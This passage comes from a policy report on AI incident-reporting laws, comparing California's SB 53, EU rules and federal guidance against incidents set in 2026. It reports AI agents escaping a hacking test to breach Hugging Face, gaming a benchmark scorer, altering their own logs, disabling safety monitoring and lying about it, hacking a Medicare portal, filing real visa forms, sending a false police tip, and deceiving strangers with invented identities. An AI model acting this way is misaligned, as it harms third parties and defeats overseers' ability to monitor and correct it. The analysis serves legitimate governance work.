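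Tests before release cannot supply all of this information. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on how people use a model and may become apparent only after its release. A reporting system can reveal a harm that no regulator thought to list, if the law defines incidents by their results rather than their causes.

Once a reporting channel exists, governments can also use it for new subjects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) examines how much of their work AI companies hand over to AI systems. Companies disclose this sporadically, each using its own measures, and the most extensive independent assessment so far left out most of the decisive evidence. The paper proposes that companies include the information in the frameworks and transparency reports that state laws already require, or give it to the authorities confidentially.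 Without those laws, a government would have to create a channel before it could ask for the information.

Officials also need practice handling incidents. An office that has handled dozens of minor reports will know which engineers to call, which questions to ask and how long a company usually takes to answer. Officials are much better off learning this from a minor incident, such as an AI agent deleting some files, than during an attack on a power grid. But they will learn very little if the office merely files the reports or lacks staff who can understand them.

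The laws also turn some voluntary promises into binding ones. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety framework might have broken no law. A large developer in California now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which gives journalists, customers and employees a chance to object. The fine is a weak deterrent because $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it, so supporters have to rely more on embarrassment and legal trouble.

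A binding framework also helps employees who report safety problems. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that whistleblower laws often protect people who report illegal conduct, but releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy might not be illegal. Under SB 53, an engineer who sees the company skip a promised test can report a legal violation rather than a disagreement about risk. However, the law protects only a limited group of employees.

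Legislators can use the results to improve the law. The California Report recommends starting with a narrow set of reportable events, because systems in other fields have collected so many trivial reports that officials struggled to find the important ones. Officials should then review the reports often and widen the criteria where they find gaps. California has similarly amended its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats emerged. The best defence of SB 53's narrow definition of an incident is that it can be widened later, but this defence works only if somebody does widen it.

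Finally, companies may take more care when they know that outsiders will see the results. A developer that must publish its risk assessments has a reason to do them properly, and to catch up if it compares badly with its rivals. But *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which supports reporting, warns that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The American laws are open to this problem because they let each developer decide which tests to promise.

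### The proposals that came first

Most of these ideas are older than SB 53. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a reporting system in April 2024. At the time, the main public database of AI incidents held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses. They wanted reporting to make people aware of new risks, improve companies' safety practices and show policymakers where to act. Under their proposal, developers would tell governments about their training methods and upcoming models. They would also share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers.

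Kolt and colleagues proposed that only developers who contributed reports should receive them, to prevent free-riding. Companies would keep their trade secrets from competitors, and reports shared with other developers could leave out the name of the company involved. If governments made reporting compulsory, they could offer a safe harbour from legal liability and punish companies that misreported.

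The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how other industries collect incident reports and concluded that no single channel was enough. In healthcare, for instance, voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. CSET proposed combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and groups outside the mandate, and "citizen" reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, much as accident boards do in transport. At the time, CSET found no significant legislative effort in the United States to create such a system.

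Others suggested smaller first steps. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane urged the British government to build its own capacity to investigate incidents so that it would stop learning about new kinds of harm from the news. He suggested it start by reporting failures in its own use of AI.

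Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the most demanding proposal in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. Suppose the developer claimed that its model could not help an amateur break into a computer network. If an amateur then used the model to do so, the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours, even if the break-in did no damage. The government could investigate, then order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

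Congress enacted none of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) describes two federal bills, one to create a public database of AI incidents and another to commission a report on how to build one. The second passed a House committee in September 2024, but neither became law. The states and the European Union adopted only some of the ideas.

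| Proposal | Early advocate | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory reports from developers | CSET | In force in California and the EU; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
| Reports from the public | CSET | California's portal accepts them |
| Reports of near misses | Kolt and colleagues | State laws cover few, mainly cases in which a model deceives its developer |
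| Sharing reports among developers that contribute | Kolt and colleagues | No state law creates such an exchange |
| Safe harbour for honest reports | Kolt and colleagues | Still a proposal |
| Independent investigation of serious incidents | CSET | Neither the state laws nor the EU rules require it |
| Power to order a fix | Ortega | The EU's AI Office can require a provider to reduce a risk; the state offices that receive reports cannot |

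Supporters of the rules are still asking for most of what the rules lack. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations, a trial of safe harbours, and rules on which data companies must preserve. Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) calls for reporting that does not depend on the large developers at all. Researchers at the University of Toronto had shown that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. Frontier developers might not see such an attack, so they could not be relied on to report it.

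### What supporters concede and what would prove them wrong

None of these supporters claims that a report or a published framework makes a model safe. Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency is often insufficient without ways to verify what companies disclose. They take seriously the worry about "transparency washing", in which pursuing disclosure replaces real change, and acknowledge that companies in other fields often fail to file even mandatory reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says that "mere transparency is insufficient". The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to the stricter SB 1047, but calls the law a "first step" whose value will depend on how the state carries it out.

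Almost any law can be defended as a first step, so the argument needs a test it could fail. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* offers usable criteria in its assessment of national reporting systems: whether a country's rules explicitly cover near misses, whether institutions have formal arrangements for passing on what they learn, and whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents. A state that still failed all three after several years would have built very little ability to govern.

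Other results would also count against the view. Officials might learn nothing from the reports that companies had not already announced. Several years might pass without anyone changing a definition, a safety standard or a law because of a report. Companies might make their frameworks vaguer now that breaking them carries a penalty, or run fewer tests to avoid awkward results. California's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, will give an early indication, though an empty one would be hard to interpret because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that the definition was too narrow or that companies had not reported incidents.

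The OpenAI breach counts against the strongest version of the claim. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to GovAI, but SB 53 did not require it to tell California. A report would not have guaranteed an explanation of the breach either. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) found that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a company must keep.

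Supporters can reply that the breach exposed a gap and prompted detailed proposals to close it, which is how a first law is supposed to improve. But the public facts came from the two companies and from outside investigators whom OpenAI chose to let in.

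## The case for narrow duties and voluntary sharing

Supporters of a third position accept that governments need more information about frontier AI, but they would legally require companies to report only a few serious, clearly defined events. People would report near misses and warning signs through voluntary, confidential channels, where they could describe their own mistakes without fear of punishment.

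The main statement of this position is *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's members are the developers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the companies that would file the reports are recommending how much they should have to report. They have an obvious interest in narrow requirements, but they also know better than most outsiders what stops their engineers and lawyers from writing things down.

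### How the Forum would divide the information

The Frontier Model Forum separates incident reporting from two activities that people often confuse with it. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, as when one developer warns others about a new way around its safeguards. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage. The Forum's brief argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary sharing channels, and that sharing information there should never trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less if it did.

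The Forum's members signed an agreement of this kind in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its tests or fixing its own weaknesses.

Such a channel could fill one of the largest gaps in the state laws, which do not require anyone to share one developer's lessons with the others. The Forum writes that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gives no examples, and outsiders cannot check the claim because the exchange is confidential. The channel also reached only the six members. In May the Forum was still exploring how to include other developers and governments, so officials could not rely on it for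 information.

### Too many reports

The Frontier Model Forum and the California Report both warn that trivial reports would make the important ones hard to find. The Forum adds that vague definitions lead companies to differ on what counts as reportable, so nobody can compare the results.

A duty to report near misses is workable only if the law excludes routine ones or lets companies group them. If ten developers each reported 150 near misses a year, an office would receive 1,500 reports, or about six each working day, which a few specialists could read. But if each developer ran 100 million agent sessions a year and had to report the one in 10,000 in which an agent exceeded its permissions, the office would receive 100,000 reports a year.

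Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), would require only a light report for a wide range of events and reserve more onerous demands for a narrower range. A company still containing an incident could send a simple notice and explain the details later. This would also answer the Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when companies are expected to have already found the root cause. In any case, companies can submit the short statement that the state laws require without finishing an investigation.

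### Candour and the fear of punishment

The strongest reason for keeping near misses out of mandatory reports is that companies report less honestly when they fear the consequences. In a useful account of an agent's escape from a test environment, a company might explain that an engineer noticed the weakness in March and a manager postponed the repair. This would help other developers avoid the same mistake, but it would also help a plaintiff's lawyer, a prosecutor or a competitor. If the company expects any of these people to read the report, its lawyers will probably remove those details.

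The state laws reduce this danger by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from competitors and journalists. The exemption does not by itself stop an authority from penalising a company for what it has admitted.

A company that volunteers information may also attract attention that a quieter rival avoids, as Arnold and Llerena warned in July 2026. Anthropic's experience that autumn fits the warning. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government,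 and the White House's AI task force responded by telling all AI companies that they must disclose such incidents, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

Some invented numbers show how a company might weigh the choice. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost it $20 million in legal fees and lost business. Concealing the incident would cost $50 million if the truth came out, and there is a 25% chance of that. The expected cost of silence is

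0.25 × $50 million = $12.5 million,

so a company that thinks only of money stays silent. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $10 million would make honesty cheaper. So would inspectors or whistleblowers who raised the chance of exposure to 50%, because silence would then cost $25 million. Governments can use both methods at once.

Fear of punishment is a reason to protect reports, but it does not show that reports should be optional. Aviation regulators give pilots who report their own mistakes some immunity, and an AI law could give similar protection to developers that file mandatory reports. The better argument for voluntary sharing is that a duty to report near misses is hard to enforce. If only three engineers saw the event, no authority will know that a report is missing. Even so, a legal duty gives those engineers a rule to cite when a manager would rather not report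 it.

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasts ordinary liability, a "stick" that deters harm and compensates victims, with immunity, a "carrot" for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Complete immunity, however, would let a careless developer cause damage, report it promptly and owe nothing. A more limited safe harbour could stop officials from using the report against the company but leave the company liable for any harm that others could prove without the report.

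### The White House recommendation on liability

The argument about candour has gained support in Washington. On 12 November 2026, officials from President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, recommended that federal agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. They wanted to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). They thought the existing standards for action after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

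A month earlier, the administration had taken nearly the opposite approach. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration's "embrace of legal liability" as a way to enforce AI safety. The task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and resolve security incidents.

The November account relies on one unnamed official's description of a private meeting. A Reuters story based on an official statement, The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), reports that the task force discussed how a different group, providers of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies, could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Both accounts may be accurate, but the two policies are very different because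 a power company that admits to being hacked is usually a victim, while a developer whose agent did the hacking may be at fault.

Even on the first account, the protection would be limited. If federal agencies held back, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. A developer that discovered an incident in the eleventh month would also have to guess whether the protection would last.

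Congress has given some information sharing firmer protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange information about digital threats, but The Express Tribune reported that it was due to expire in December 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, warned in September that a lapse could change how companies decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a federal group, announced in July, for sharing information about such vulnerabilities between AI developers and essential services. The group could face the same difficulty if the law lapses.

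### A company that looks less hard

Kolt and colleagues worry that disclosure duties discourage rigorous testing, and Arnold and Llerena describe the clearest case. If a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company benefits from skipping it or doing it badly. The American rules on internal use are vulnerable to this because each developer largely decides how thorough its assessments are.

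Making reports voluntary would remove the penalty for assessing models, but it would not give companies a reason to assess them. Arnold and Llerena would instead have the law require a minimum level of assessment, so that a company could not avoid reporting by staying ignorant. They also suggest periodic reports, which would reduce the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that officials can learn from a problem without punishing whoever uncovered it. This would work less well in frontier AI than in an industry with thousands of firms, because there are so few developers that an official could often guess which one had filed a report.

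### Cost and unproven benefit

Developers also deal with several governments at once. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal law that overrides state laws. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would partly do this. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

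The current state laws are not much of a patchwork, since all three define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note. A company could prepare one report to the strictest standard and send it to each state. The differences between American and European rules are larger, and those among the states could grow as they amend their laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that states and countries disagree over key definitions and scope, but it also described the American states as laboratories for testing different approaches. A federal law passed now would end those trials before most had produced results.

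Other sceptics doubt that rules for developers are worth their cost. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), surveys the three state laws and their provisions on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Two writers at the institute have criticised a focus on developers or on government control. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is just as important, and that frontier developers cannot and should not be expected to manage risk alone. A hospital or bank controls many of the safeguards around the AI it uses, but it could not have prevented a breach that began inside a developer's own test.

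Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, goes further and argues that mandatory government vetting would do little for security while harming innovation and competition. He was objecting to a possible federal approval process for new models, so his argument applies less strongly to the state laws, which require no such approval.

The benefit of the state laws is unproven, but only California's is in force, so strong evidence could hardly exist yet. The direct cost of compliance is probably modest for the companies that bear the full duties. Ten extra staff at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Delays and cautious legal advice could cost more, but those costs are harder to measure.

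### What developers promised and what they did

Before the state laws took effect, the largest American developers had promised little about reporting incidents. In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's basic standard. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from the other three.

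Some AI companies did publish extensively about misuse. OpenAI had issued regular reports since February 2024 on how it disrupted influence campaigns and other malicious uses, and Anthropic and Google had published similar accounts. These reports mostly describe outsiders misusing a model, which makes the company look vigilant. A company has less reason to volunteer a report that its own agent escaped its controls.

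The companies have since promised more. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that focuses on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord is not legally binding. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord.

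Companies have also disclosed more incidents since the Hugging Face breach. According to The Express Tribune, they often waited weeks or months to do so, and in some cases disclosed an incident only after independent researchers had discovered it. Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. Arnold had concluded by August, in remarks published by LawAI, that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

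The delays are strong evidence against relying on voluntary reports for events of this kind. They do not refute the Forum's whole position, because the Forum accepts mandatory reports of serious events and wrote its brief two months before the breach became public. But many of the 2026 incidents caused little damage, so reporting them would have been voluntary under a narrow definition of "serious".

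Companies may not report an incident, even under a legal duty, when the scope of that duty is unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, to the European AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal that June. LawAI attributes the underreporting partly to uncertainty about what the Act covers. It recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

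## Do the legal definitions catch the incidents that matter?

The state laws require a developer to report an event only if it is a "critical safety incident". The hardest test of that definition so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, but California officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

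### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in isolated environments with no direct internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

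Between 8 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to work alone set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.

OpenAI did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An internal alert on 19 July started an investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's agents a day later. OpenAI told Hugging Face and published its first account on 21 July.

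An agent had left its first note for other agents as early as 12 May, and another had gained internet access on 26 May. One team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They closed one route, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had both the message board and internet access again. OpenAI now calls the whole episode a "warning shot".

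At OpenAI's invitation, the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents had used the message board. Within four hours they had a way to produce the answer to any task, so they did not need to steal answers from Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

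That differs from the first public explanation. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test and broke into Hugging Face to get them. The company published the statement a day after tracing the attack, so an error is unsurprising. But a report filed within 72 hours would probably have contained the same mistake.

The investigators agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or whether the company investigated and repaired it properly. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, which is evidence of their independence. But the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May and how they responded, and other developers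 would want that information to avoid the same failure.

### The four categories

Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for California legislators, sets out the four categories of critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois also use:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or modifies or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
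2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

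The first category does not cover the breach because nobody was hurt. For the same reason, it would not cover the theft of even the most dangerous model until someone used the model to injure a person.

The breach partly fits the second category. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the breach involved both. But the harm fell far short of the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

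The event fits the third category almost exactly, since OpenAI's agents acted for days in ways the company neither wanted nor knew about. It falls outside the category only because the loss of control injured nobody.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

That leaves the deception category, which requires an event to meet several conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might meet one or more of them but doubted that it met them all. The later investigation makes some conditions easier to judge.

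*Deceptive techniques against the developer.* The agents had tried to hide things, though nobody outside OpenAI could tell in July. More than 7% of the transcripts that Greenblatt and colleagues examined contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, and agents also altered some logs of their own actions. But the falsified outputs were trials that a reader would easily notice, and the agents did not manage to change the records from which the transcripts came. The investigators concluded that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans"; the agents were trying to fool the scorer. Since a developer relies on its scorer to measure what a model can do, fooling the scorer could reasonably count as deceiving the developer, but the statutes leave this open.

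The statutes require the deception to be aimed at subverting controls or monitoring. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but mainly by exploiting security flaws, and most of their deception served to protect their test results. Tampering with action logs fits the requirement best, though a company could argue that its agents did this to protect their scores, not to escape supervision.

The deception must occur *outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour*. This exemption is sensible because safety researchers often deliberately provoke models into deception and would otherwise have to report each success. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company. They therefore considered this condition arguably met. A lawyer for the developer could respond that a hacking test with reduced safeguards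 is designed to elicit surprising hacks.

Arnold and Llerena expected *materially increased catastrophic risk* to be the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries. But the condition concerns what an event demonstrates about risk, and OpenAI has written that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A regulator could cite that statement against the company, which could reply that almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat and that the statutes do not define how much is material.

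A good lawyer could argue either side of this, and such a definition leaves the first decision to the company, which has to make it too early. The best evidence about deception came from outsiders who read the agents' recorded reasoning, and it appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack. A company that waits until it is sure its model deceived it may need a full investigation to learn whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it first.

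### California's answer, and the wording that legislators took out

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow's answer is clearly right for the three categories that require harm, but it is less certain for the deception category, because he gave it 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of altered logs.

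Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach through several "pathways", and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when technical controls failed critically, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It did not require proof of deception or injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach demonstrably increased that risk.

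The European rules seem to have worked better, at least for initial notification. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, and the European Code of Practice treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in its own right. The notice does not prove that OpenAI was legally required to send it, since a cautious company might report a doubtful case. GovAI points out that the European rules did not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

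An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved it by 10 votes to 0. Before the committee analysed the bill again on 11 September 2025, Wiener amended it "to address opposition concerns". One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm", and another cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Two technology industry groups still opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted further changes.

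Without the harm condition, the third category would end after "loss of control of a frontier model", and OpenAI would have had little room to argue that the breach fell outside it. Its report would have been due around 4 August, 15 days after it traced the attack. By then California already knew about the breach from the news, but OpenAI did not publicly describe the agents' message board until a security conference on 5 August.

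### The other incidents of 2026

After the breach, companies searched their records and found more cases, including some that had begun months earlier. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, lists three in which Anthropic's models hacked real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed all three cases on 30 July.

Anthropic's two stranger cases became public in October. In one, described earlier, a model filed visa applications. In the other, a model submitted a false homicide tip through the Philadelphia police department's website on 18 July (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). If an officer had read and believed the tip, the police might have wasted days on a murder that never happened or questioned an innocent person. A spam filter made that less likely, rather than any safeguard of Anthropic's.

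The most serious of these cases for a government was in Australia. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

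| Incident | Occurred | Detected by the developer | Affected party notified | Made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 8–13 July, after signs in May | Alert on 19 July; traced on 20 July | Hugging Face had detected it by 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role by 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | May and August | By October | By October | October |
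| Anthropic model sends false police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | By 9 October |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June | By September | September | By November |

The police waited 81 days for Anthropic's call, the date of which comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). All but a week or two of that time passed before Anthropic had noticed anything. Reporting deadlines run from discovery or reasonable belief, so a stricter deadline would have shortened the wait only slightly. According to Hoefer, the police complained about slow detection as well as slow reporting.

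None of these three cases appears to meet the state definition. They injured nobody, and based on public information, the models did not deceive their developers. New York and Illinois will apply the same definition from January 2027, so a repeat of any of these cases would probably go unreported there too.

A narrower problem is that the state definition covers only deception of the model's own developer. The Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported that a government evaluator ran 122 cybersecurity challenges and found that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations online. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade strangers to accept malicious code, and altered earlier records when someone challenged it. The definition doesn't cover this deception because the agent deceived members of the public while someone other than its developer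 was testing it. Anthropic's three hacks also began at an outside evaluator, so the controls that failed may not have been the developer's own.

OpenAI's later disclosures include the closest match to the deception category. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two more, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so.

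In this case, the agent weakened the developer's own monitoring and then lied to the developer's staff about it. But the statute covers deception used "to subvert" monitoring, which may not include lying about it afterwards. OpenAI also suggested that the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, though it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. If that suggestion is right, the case might not demonstrate increased catastrophic risk.

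### Who has no duty to report

A company can cause the same kind of incident without being covered by the laws, because they apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. A small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model, gives it access to a customer's bank account and loses control of it would not be covered. California's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal reference site Counsel Stack, encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but does not require it.

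There are many such agents. Matias and Zhang write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded ones were meant to run in unconstrained environments. They would base the duty to report on an agent's autonomy, where it operates and which tools it can use, instead of on how much computing power went into the model. This would cover the small firm's banking agent, but it would also give thousands of businesses, most of them without safety staff, a duty that now falls on a handful.

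Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a different gap. A developer that trains a large one must report the critical safety incidents it discovers, but it cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so it could comply fully and never file a report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties for the whole supply chain, including companies that deploy a model. A criminal who downloads a model would not report anything, so the authorities would learn of some incidents only from victims. California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from victims but does not have to review them.

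### The federal definition

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance with a much wider definition. As Hoefer describes the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being told to, takes significant action that undermines the rules or safeguards its operator uses to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. Nobody outside the developer needs to be affected. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

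This definition avoids most of the problems with the state laws. An official can apply it without establishing an injury, an intention to deceive or a link to mass casualties. Because it refers to the operator of an agent, it can cover a test run by an outside evaluator. The word "significant" leaves the most room for argument.

| Event | State laws: critical safety incident? | Federal guidance: control incident? |
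| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents gain internet access, late May | No | Yes, or at least a near miss |
| Hugging Face breach | Arguable; California said no | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Probably |
| False police tip | No | Probably |
| Medicare portal breach | Probably not | Probably |
| Agents weaken OpenAI's monitoring and one denies it | Arguable | Probably |
| Outsiders steal a model's weights and injure nobody (hypothetical) | No | No |

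The first row may be the most important. If OpenAI had been obliged to report control incidents within 15 days of discovery, a report on the unauthorised internet access would have been due in mid-June, about four weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The report could have helped even if the state official who read it did nothing. Someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and a manager would probably have had to approve it, which could have brought the message board to the attention of the people who later restarted the tests without understanding it.

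The federal definition also leaves out most cases in which a person causes the trouble, because it covers agents that cross a boundary without instructions. The guidance classifies the theft of a model by hackers as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. It excludes actions that an adversary directs, so an agent tricked by an attacker's hidden instructions does not cause a control incident. A model that helps design a weapon at its user's request has crossed no boundary unless its operator had forbidden such help. The state laws would cover some of these cases, but only after people had been hurt.

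Arnold and Llerena would choose incidents for what people can learn from them. A company would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that showed a safety or security failure. Officials could drop a type of event once it was well understood. This would catch nearly everything in the table, including the theft. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting an unexpected event could claim to have expected it. The federal test is easier to enforce, because an investigator can compare an agent's instructions with the record of what it did.

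### What wider definitions would cost

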